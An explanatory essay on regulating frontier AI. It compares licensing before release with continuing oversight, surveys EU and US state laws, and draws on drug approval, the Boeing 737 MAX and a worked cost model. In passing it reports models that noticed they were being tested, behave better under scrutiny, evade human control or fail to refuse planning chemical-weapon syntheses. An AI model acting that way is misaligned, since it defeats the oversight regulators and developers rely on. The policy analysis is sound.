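# Adaptive regulation and standing regulatory oversight for frontier AI

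## Two ways to regulate a frontier model: approve it once or keep watching

A government can try to limit the dangers of an advanced AI model in two ways. It can examine the model before release and then permit or forbid the release, as a drug regulator does with a new medicine. Or it can have a regulator monitor the model for as long as people use it, collect information from the company behind it, and order changes when something goes wrong. Older regulators mostly do both. Aviation authorities, for example, certify an aircraft type before it carries passengers and can still ground it years later. The right mix for AI is unsettled and depends largely on whether anyone can establish, at a single point in time, that a model is safe and will stay safe.

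### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used a narrower definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They limited the term to highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The definition covers models that could have such capabilities because nobody can reliably predict which ones will. They conceded that it was too loose for a statute and suggested the amount of computing power used in training as an initial way to identify these models, a measure legislators have since adopted.

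Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably does what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. Some researchers hope to find a method that solves it permanently. In the risk-management view, keeping AI systems aligned is a task that never ends, like keeping an airline safe. If that view is right, no test before release can be enough, and a state has to work out what it must be able to do year after year.

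Approval regulation, usually in the form of licensing, requires testing and lets a regulator forbid release based on the results. Under standing oversight, a permanent body keeps gathering information and can act at any time after release. Adaptive regulation means that the regulator revises the rules themselves as evidence comes in. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes this as a cycle in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, monitor what happens and change the controls accordingly.

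Standing oversight and adaptive regulation usually go together, but either can exist without the other. A permanent inspectorate may enforce rules that have not changed in twenty years, and a parliament may rewrite a statute every three years on fresh evidence without employing inspectors. Approval need not be a single event, since a licence can carry conditions and an expiry date.

### Why a check before release goes out of date

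An approval rests on tests of one version of a model, using the tools and testing methods available at the time. Developers then keep changing the model. They train it further, rewrite its standing instructions and adjust its safeguards, sometimes under the same product name. Abilities can also jump without a new model. Xavier points to large recent gains from training after the main training run and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues asked developers to repeat their risk assessments and update their safeguards whenever significant new information about a released model emerged.

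Users are the next source of surprise. Chatbots and programming interfaces put a general-purpose model into many products, some of them in safety-critical industries, and its users try things that no test team thought of. Some of these uses may be harmful, but users will also find harmless ones that a cautious regulator would never have imagined when it weighed the benefits.

Tools also matter, because a model that only writes text can do much less harm than the same model with internet access and the ability to run code. Anderljung and colleagues cite an early experiment in which researchers gave a language model both, along with hardware manuals and remote control of an automated laboratory. The resulting agent did not always refuse to plan and run syntheses of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Testing the model without these tools could have measured its knowledge of chemistry, but not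 what it would do with a laboratory. Tests of a single copy are likewise weak evidence of what many copies will do when they exchange messages and divide up a task.

Approval tied to release also leaves a gap around internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model inside the company. Companies use new models for their own coding and research before the public sees them, so approval at release comes too late to cover that use, and it never comes for models that aren't released. SB 53, California's frontier-model law, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

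Testing before release is still useful, because a model that fails badly should not be released, whatever happens afterwards. But a pass is evidence about the configuration that was tested, and it loses value as the configuration changes. How fast it loses value is an empirical question, and the rate probably differs between tests of a model's knowledge of virology, for example, and tests of its behaviour as an agent on somebody's network.

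### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who wrote on technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms exist or are coming, and must be able to change the technology to avoid them. These two conditions seldom hold together. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify changing it. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

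Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people designed and used cars, but impossible to foresee air pollution or lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but other technologies have come to depend on the car, so changing it means changing many of them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that control also meets political resistance from groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its survival. The dilemma is now familiar to scholars of science and technology, according to the policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a recent version of it in AI policy, the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to harm.

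Approval regulation tries to deal with the first half of the problem by predicting better. Collingridge thought this was hopeless for a new technology and focused on the second half. He advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little expense. Standing oversight applies that advice through an institution. Monitoring and incident reports help people notice mistakes sooner, and powers over the developer speed up correction.

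Croy reasonably objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. If prediction were impossible, nobody could judge whether future mistakes would be bad enough to justify the expense, or even know what to monitor. In 1908, for example, nobody had the foresight or the instruments to watch for air pollution. Croy answers that prediction is possible to varying degrees. People working on a new technology should include some easily corrected options among those they develop, and the case for spending more on the ability to correct mistakes grows as they learn which failures are dangerous.

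That seems right, and it fits frontier models better than Collingridge's assumption of total ignorance. Regulators already have a list of feared harms, though possibly an incomplete one, and can aim their monitoring at it. They also have some idea which decisions they could reverse. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it quickly, though customers who have built products on it will complain. A developer that publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies. The decision to release them is then the last one that anybody can easily correct, so Collingridge's reasoning favours careful review beforehand. The dilemma is therefore a reason to consider how quickly a mistake would show and how much of it could still be undone, but it does not by itself settle the choice between approving a model once and continuing to watch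 it.

### The laws that apply

Most of the direct evidence on how governments are handling this choice for AI comes from four laws, the EU AI Act and one statute from each of three American states. The dates below for the state laws come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the payments-industry news site The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

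| Law | Developers it covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules on general-purpose models) | All that place a general-purpose model on the EU market; extra duties for models with systemic risk, a status the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
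| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration already open |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027; annual independent audits from 2028 |

In December 2026, then, only the European and Californian laws bind anyone.

The European law has the widest reach. Every provider (a developer that puts a model on the market) must document its general-purpose models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable of these models, which the law calls models with systemic risk, must also deal with risks of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include chemical, biological and nuclear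 incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and has opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office.

The Act also regulates AI systems according to their use. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, so they do not yet apply. The bans on certain practices and the requirements to label AI-generated content already apply, and national authorities share enforcement of these with the AI Office.

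American states have passed AI laws despite federal disapproval. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to. The Justice Department has joined the developer xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's law imposes similar duties with a different reporting deadline. Illinois is the first state to add a mandatory yearly outside audit.

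The federal government's scheme is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Congress has passed no frontier-model statute. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that after AI executives met the president in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised no legislation.

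The public knows little about how the voluntary scheme works. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with sponsors from both parties, would go much further. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan. According to BillTrack50's summary, the largest developers would face continuing assessments by licensed outside bodies, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws contain.

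All these schemes have to decide which models to cover. A threshold based on training computation is easy to apply but will miss models that gained their abilities in other ways. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency instead designates a "covered frontier model" based on classified tests of cyber capabilities. These tests measure the danger more directly, at least for hacking, but developers and the public cannot check a classified threshold.

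None of the four laws requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. On paper, Europe and the three states have chosen to monitor models, while the federal government asks to see them early but has no power to block their release. Whether the monitoring amounts to standing oversight depends on what regulators can see and do after a model is released.

That work has several linked parts. Somebody decides whether a model may be released, and on what conditions. The developer monitors it in use and tells the regulator when something serious happens. The regulator inspects, so it doesn't have to take the developer's word, and orders corrections. It then uses what it learns to revise the rules. Somebody also has to pay for all this, including the salaries of inspectors who could earn far more at the companies they inspect. A failure in any part weakens the rest.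 For example, an incident report does little good if nobody at the regulator can interpret it, or if the person who can has no power to order a change.

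## Licensing and certification before release

Neither the EU nor any of the three states requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so evidence on how approval works has to come from older industries. The standard case is drug approval, which political scientists have studied for decades. It is what people have in mind when they call for "an FDA for AI", referring to the US Food and Drug Administration.

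### How drug approval works

A company with a new drug first tests it on animals. Before trying it on people, the company must register it with the FDA as an investigational new drug, so the regulator knows about the trials from the start. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though less precisely. The company then submits an enormous dossier of trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label, and the FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug.

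FDA approval of a drug comes with conditions. The label states the approved uses and the warnings, and the FDA inspects the factories and often orders further trials. It also collects reports of side effects and can later change the label or take the drug off the market.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) stress in *An FDA for AI?* that approval regulation combines mandatory tests with a veto that depends on the results. Many rules have only one of these features. For example, Carpenter (2024) notes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same argument, that the FDA inspects food but doesn't approve most of it before sale.

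A company left to itself would stop testing once it expected the product to be profitable. A regulator with the power to veto release usually wants stronger evidence, so the company keeps testing until it thinks it can persuade the regulator. It also tests in the way the regulator prescribes, because other results may not count. Most of the cost of drug approval therefore comes from the trials rather than the final decision.

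A 1906 US law let the government inspect drugs already on sale and remove bad ones, but companies could start selling most drugs without permission. In 1937 a preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and Congress made approval before sale mandatory the next year. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required proof of effectiveness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites this history as evidence that industries tend to get rigorous outside scrutiny only after people have died. AI policy has so far resembled the 1906 arrangement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain models to report test results to the government but gave nobody the power to block a release based on those results.

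Drug companies have another reason to behave well. Patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones, so even a rich company depends on future approvals. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a good reputation with the regulator raises the chance of the next approval and shortens the wait for it. A company that hid bad news about an old drug would put its future ones at risk. The same incentive should apply in frontier AI, where the leading developers release new models several times a year and customers move quickly to the newest. It would have little effect on a company that planned only one release.

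### Whether frontier models meet the conditions

Approval works for drugs partly because drugs and the companies that make them have properties that suit it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list these properties and ask how far frontier AI shares them. Some of the answers have changed since then.

A regulator needs an identifiable product to license. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients. Frontier models keep changing after release, so someone must decide when a changed model is a new product that needs a new approval, and a report of harm from one version may not apply to the next. Neural networks in aircraft raise the same difficulty. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between machine learning, in which engineers keep revising a system as data come in, and aviation standards, which expect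 a fixed sequence of documented stages.

Lawmakers can set a fixed threshold for when a modified model counts as new. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This rule is easy to apply, but a modification that uses far less computation can remove a model's safeguards.

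Identifying the companies is much easier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says that Reuters, reporting on a Senate draft bill, named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, though they admit this is unproven. They also worried that cheaper training and clever modification of existing models might multiply the number of developers. That has not happened among developers of the most advanced models, but the number of firms is a real problem further down, because the many businesses that build products on these models make decisions that affect safety, often without the staff or inside information to test properly.

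Frontier models are furthest from meeting the condition that risk be measurable. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. Liver damage, for example, has standard measurements, and trials involve enough patients to estimate how often it happens. AI regulators may be able to identify a harm but not estimate its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Worse, they may not identify the harm at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with the stress tests that regulators run on financial firms. Both examine only scenarios that somebody has already thought of. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not imagine a large enough fall in house prices.

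Testing has improved since then, particularly for hacking and biology, where evaluators can give a model a dangerous task and see whether it succeeds. These tests measure ability, and estimating the probability of disaster from them requires assumptions about who will use the model and what defences they will meet. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) still finds no verifiable risk thresholds in AI regulation and contrasts this with aviation, whose software standard, DO-178, requires a traceable record of how engineers built and checked each program. The contrast is fair, but conventional software is easier to check because engineers have a list of what it must do, and nobody has a complete list for a general-purpose model. Models may also behave better in tests than in use, a concern that Carpenter and Ezell raised in 2024. Since 2025, developers' own reports have described cases in which models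 wrote during a test that they were probably being tested.

The last conditions concern what the regulator can observe. A drug trial is hard to hide because it needs hospitals, patients and outside statisticians, and an unapproved drug is hard to sell because insurers won't pay for it. But an AI developer can train, test and use a model entirely on servers it controls. Very large training runs leave traces, such as the bill for computing power, and the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the computation threshold for systemic risk. What happens inside the company afterwards is harder to see. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models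 (ARI, 2026). The signatories want mandatory audits, so they are not neutral, but outsiders have no good way to check their claim.

The companies' commitments so far are voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the heads of leading developers signed an accord with the president in September that commits each company to internal controls and an independent external auditor. The president called it "morally binding". An auditor hired by the developer may see a lot of information, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a release would need a right to the same information.

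Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the conditions for effective approval might not exist yet, perhaps most importantly because there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They did not rule approval out. Drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form, and a regulator could learn what to measure from lighter rules such as incident reporting. They also recognized that waiting is risky, because the worst harms may leave no second chance to learn. In 2026 a regulator could plausibly run an approval procedure for three companies, but its decisions would rest on expert judgement about a handful of tests, without anything like the statistics behind a drug approval.

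### Licensing a model or its developer

Aviation regulators license products and companies separately. A type certificate covers the design of an aircraft, and a production certificate covers a manufacturer's system for building copies of it. AI regulators could likewise license models, the companies that develop them, or both.

A model licence permits the release of one system based on its test results. It ties the decision to the system that could cause harm, but regulators must decide when a changed model counts as a new one. A developer licence covers the company's practices, such as how it secures model weights, assesses risks and records incidents. It stays valid as models change, and withdrawing it threatens the whole business. However, it is weaker evidence about any single model's safety, since a competent company can still produce a dangerous one.

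A developer's licence can also take effect earlier, during development. Thieves can copy an unreleased model, whereas drugs that fail in trials usually go unused and harm nobody. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that AI, unlike aviation software, may pose risks during development. There are precedents for requiring permission at that stage. Anderljung and colleagues mention experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and the US programme that requires laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens to register and accept inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing such a requirement in steps. Companies would first tell the government about planned frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and in time perhaps need approval to begin.

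The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, but not for general-purpose models as such. The provider writes technical documentation, checks its design and quality controls against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that the system complies, and attaches the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, nobody outside the company takes part. Some biometric systems need a certificate from a notified body, a testing organization designated by a national authority. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products.

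Carpenter and Ezell treat this as a rule about market entry that falls outside approval regulation, because no regulator weighs test results and decides. The company decides for itself whether it has met the requirements, and the state checks afterwards, if at all. This is much cheaper and faster than licensing, and it may be adequate where the requirements are precise. Only the fear of later fines or lawsuits gives a company much reason to run more tests than it would otherwise choose to. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, so there is no experience yet of how well companies assess themselves under the Act.

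### The licensing proposals of 2023

Licensing first received serious attention in American AI policy in 2023. In July, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps one to develop it. They thought licensing that year's models could impose burdens out of proportion to the danger. They reserved it for activities where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate.

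In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces. It called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework would mostly have licensed developers rather than models, since its conditions covered company practices and set no standard for a particular model to meet.

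Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, as Inside Privacy reported in *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but Congress passed no licensing law. The same senators later introduced the narrower *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

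However, the bill sets no pass mark. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model no matter how badly the tests went, so there is no veto like the one that makes drug trials matter. The bill includes licensing only as a topic for the Secretary of Energy to cover in recommendations due within 360 days. The tracker LegisLetter, in *S. 2938* (2025), lists no action after the bill was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. Senate negotiators have since revived the veto in a draft that Stan describes, which would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court. When Stan wrote in September, the negotiators had not published any text.

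### A certificate that failed: the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification meets Carpenter and Ezell's conditions about as well as any case does. The product is a physical machine, few companies make large airliners, and engineers have measured the risks for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could refuse a certificate, but it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019.

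The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, placed further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the tail surface about four times as far as in the original design.

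Under a long-standing scheme that Congress had encouraged, the FAA authorized Boeing employees to approve work on its behalf. It delegated most of the certification plans for the MAX this way, eventually including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020) that FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize and correct a malfunction within seconds, but it had not tested them with all the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

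On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly force down the nose of a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA kept it grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to limit how often it could act.

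The FAA could refuse to certify the 737 MAX, but it lacked the information to use that power well. Boeing made a safety-critical change after the important early reviews, and the people who decided on training worked from an outdated description. The case also counts against relying too much on a company's concern for its future approvals. Boeing had many future aircraft to certify, but it was also competing with Airbus, and according to the House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

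An AI regulator would probably have to delegate even more than the FAA did, since most of the people who understand a new frontier model work for its developer. Delegation can work if the regulator picks some tests to run itself and the developer reports every significant change to it. Between the two crashes, the FAA was also slow to act on strong evidence that its certificate was wrong, a separate weakness that better certification would not have fixed.

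### Approvals that last longer than a day

Regulators have several ways to keep an approval from being a single, final decision. One is conditional approval, which lets a product on sale early in return for more evidence later. The FDA often accepts a stand-in for the result that matters, such as tumour shrinkage in place of longer life, and may ask for further trials. Once a drug is earning money, its maker has less reason to finish them quickly. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, for which the makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments and submitted another 8 for review.

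Expiry dates restore some of the pressure. In the EU, a conditional approval for a medicine lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. To revoke a permanent licence, a regulator has to show that something is wrong, probably in court, while a company seeking renewal has to show that things are still going well. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a technical version in which AI chips would not perform very large training runs without a current cryptographic licence. The regulator could then end a developer's permission by not renewing the licence. A serious objection is that whoever issued such licences would hold something close to a remote off switch for the industry. The scheme also would not stop ordinary chips from running existing models.

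A regulator can withdraw a revocable licence at any time, but withdrawal becomes more disruptive as more people depend on the product, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. Airlines had hundreds of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in service when regulators grounded them in March 2019. Thousands of businesses might depend on a widely used AI model, so a regulator would also want milder options, such as ordering the developer to switch off one capability.

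Medical device regulation offers the approach that best suits software that keeps changing. Normally the maker of an approved device needs new clearance for any significant change. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. For AI-enabled devices, the FDA's final guidance of December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for each that covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the scores the new version must reach, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together. The maker can then make those changes without new clearance, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, it could retrain a program that looks for strokes in brain scans to read images from a new brand of scanner, provided that the program still caught the required share of strokes.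 The plan does not cover a change that fails its tests or gives the device a new purpose.

The EU AI Act has a similar provision. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but for systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

For a frontier model, a regulator might approve in advance any retraining that strengthens safeguards, provided the new version goes through a set of tests again and shows no marked gain in dangerous abilities. The developer would have to apply again before giving the model new tools or letting it work unsupervised for much longer. Such a plan would be harder to write than one for a stroke detector, which has one purpose and a score that measures it. Because a general-purpose model lacks both, the plan would have to say what the model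 must not become able to do, and its tests would have to be replaced regularly as models became too capable for them.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that licensing protects established companies, which can afford lawyers and the cost of applying and may help write the standards. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggest subsidies for smaller developers and light requirements for new ones. Limiting licensing to frontier models helps more, because a company that can pay for a frontier training run can pay for an application, and a university group adapting a small model shouldn't need to apply. The objection still mostly applies to developer licences with vague conditions, which a regulator can use to keep newcomers out.

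Requiring approval before release would delay a model's benefits, and slow approval of updates could also hold back safety fixes. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application, and by then a frontier model would be out of date. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an AI approval scheme would necessarily be more flexible than earlier ones. But that flexibility is not guaranteed, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that rules written too early could become rigid. Deadlines for the regulator and advance approval of routine changes would shorten the wait. Whether the remaining delay is justified depends on how much harm testing would catch in time, which economists have tried to work out formally.

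Some critics add that developers would move to countries with weaker rules. For drugs, something closer to the reverse happened, as European countries that had long demanded less evidence than the United States later moved towards the American standard. But a drug company has to satisfy American regulators to sell to Americans, wherever its laboratories are, whereas a foreign AI developer can publish a model's weights online without asking anyone.

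Among the objections to licensing, false assurance is the one the 737 MAX best supports. The public and other regulators become less vigilant once a regulator has approved something. Many aviation authorities had relied largely on the FAA's certification of the MAX. The danger is greater for AI because the tests are weaker and the public may not know it. Drug regulators address this partly through the label, which lists what the trials covered and which risks remain. A model's licence could similarly list the version, tools and tests behind the decision, and the date on which the developer must reapply.

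## When learning after release beats testing before it

Testing products before release delays their benefits and catches only some of the harmful ones. Releasing them first produces evidence that no test can supply, but people bear any harm the products do in the meantime. Economists have formally modeled this trade-off, mostly for drugs, aircraft and company mergers, and more recently for AI. In these models, the better choice depends heavily on how quickly a regulator would stop a harmful product and how much of the damage it could still undo.

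### The value of being able to undo a decision

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) set out a simple model in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. A firm wants to do something, such as buy a competitor, and nobody knows whether society will gain or lose. The regulator can forbid it at once. If the regulator allows it, everyone learns its true value to society, θ, after one period, and the regulator can then make the firm undo it at a cost k. If the regulator doesn't, the activity continues for a second period that counts n times as much as the first.

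Once θ is known, the regulator orders a reversal only if the harm still to come exceeds the cost of reversal, that is, if −nθ > k. Mildly harmful activities therefore survive, because stopping them would cost more than putting up with them. The expected value of letting the activity start is

E[θ] + n × P(keep) × E[θ | keep] − k × P(undo).

The first term is the average result of the first period, when it is too early to intervene. The second is the later value of the activities the regulator keeps, and the third is the expected loss from reversing the rest. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that the regulator should forbid the activity initially only if its expected effect is negative and the loss from reversal exceeds a certain threshold. When that loss is small, allowing an activity that does harm on average can make sense, since the regulator will keep the cases that turn out well and end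 the others.

They also find that greater uncertainty strengthens the case for going ahead, provided the average outcome stays the same. This condition matters for AI because extra uncertainty about a frontier model often means more ways for things to go badly wrong, which lowers the average.

The assumption that everyone learns the truth after one period is optimistic even for mergers. American regulators approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 and sued the company for anti-competitive behaviour six years later.

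### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new AI model has a 0.1 probability of being harmful and would stay in use for ten periods, perhaps months. A safe model produces 10 units of benefit a period, or 100 in total, and a harmful one does 60 units of harm a period, or 600 in total. If the developer releases the model and nobody monitors it, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30.

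Now suppose a regulator catches and withdraws a harmful model with probability d at the end of each period. A harmful model does harm in the first period with certainty, in the second with probability 1 − d, in the third with probability (1 − d)², and so on. Over ten periods, the expected number of harmful periods is (1 − (1 − d)^10)/d. At d = 0.5 that is about 2.0, so release is worth 90 − 0.1 × 60 × 2.0, or 78. At d = 0.1 it is about 6.5, and release is worth about 51.

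The alternative is a test that takes two periods and leaves eight for use. It catches 70% of harmful models and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones. Safe models that pass contribute 0.9 × 0.9 × 80 = 64.8, and harmful models that pass cause an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.3 × 480 = 14.4, so the test is worth 50.4. If the regulator also monitors at d = 0.5, a harmful model that passes stays in use for about 2 periods instead of 8. The expected loss falls to 3.6, and the test and monitoring together are worth about 61.

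Finally, suppose a harmful model causes its entire loss of 600 at release. Monitoring comes too late to reduce the loss, so release with monitoring is worth only 30. The test is worth 64.8 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 600 = 46.8.

| Arrangement | Harm of 60 a period | Single loss of 600 at release |
|---|---|---|
| Release without monitoring | 30 | 30 |
| Monitoring only, d = 0.1 | 51 | 30 |
| Monitoring only, d = 0.5 | 78 | 30 |
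| Test only | 50.4 | 46.8 |
| Test, then monitoring at d = 0.1 | 55 | 46.8 |
| Test, then monitoring at d = 0.5 | 61 | 46.8 |

The test loses about 25 in benefits through delay and wrongly rejected models. When monitoring is fast, it prevents only about 8 in harm, so it isn't worth having. It becomes worth adding when d falls below roughly 0.13, at which point a harmful model typically stays in use for most of its commercial life. If the harm is a single loss at release, the test is worth adding once that loss exceeds 360. Above 2,160, even a model that has passed the test has a negative expected value, and the developer should withhold it until there is a better test.

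So the same test can be wasteful or necessary, depending on detection speed and reversibility. Nobody has good estimates of d for frontier models, and it surely differs between harms. Withdrawal, which d also measures, is harder than noticing a problem, as the FAA's delay in grounding the 737 MAX showed.

The example leaves out false alarms in monitoring. It also makes monitoring as likely to catch a harmful model that passed the test as any other harmful model, which may be wrong for a model that behaves well whenever it detects scrutiny. If d were 0.1 for the harmful models the test misses and 0.5 for the others, monitoring alone would be worth about 70, and the test followed by monitoring would be worth about 55.

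### Thresholds for release and withdrawal

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018; later revised) models evidence as arriving gradually, as it usually does. In the model, a product is either good or bad, and q is the probability that it is good, given the evidence so far. Before release, the firm pays for tests, whose noisy results raise or lower q. After release, evidence is free and may arrive faster or slower than before, but a bad product does harm for as long as it is on the market.

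A regulator in charge of every decision would use three thresholds. It would abandon the product if q fell to a low value s*, release it if q rose to a high value S*, and withdraw it if q later fell to z*. Henry and colleagues prove that z* lies between s* and S*. If, for example, s* were 60%, z* 75% and S* 90%, the regulator would not approve a product with an 80% chance of being good, but would leave it on the market if it were already there.

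This apparent inconsistency arises because the model's regulator can call for more tests before release, which harm nobody, but after release can only let the product continue or stop it for good. Stopping it means losing a product that is probably fine. Real regulators can often suspend a product temporarily, as they did when they grounded the 737 MAX. A regulator that can suspend an AI model, test it again and restore it should be willing to act sooner than this analysis implies.

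In practice the firm controls much of the process. Henry and colleagues assume that it earns the same from a bad product as from a good one, because customers cannot tell the difference. Left alone, it would skip the tests, release at once and never withdraw. They compare three remedies:

- **Liability** charges the firm for as long as a bad product stays on the market. If the firm captures all the benefits of a good product, charging it for the full harm produces the ideal result. If other people share the benefits, full liability makes the firm give up on worthwhile products too early, so the charge should be lower.
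- **Withdrawal regulation** lets the regulator remove the product. The firm keeps its earnings until then, so it puts more effort into testing than it would under liability that led to withdrawal at the same threshold.
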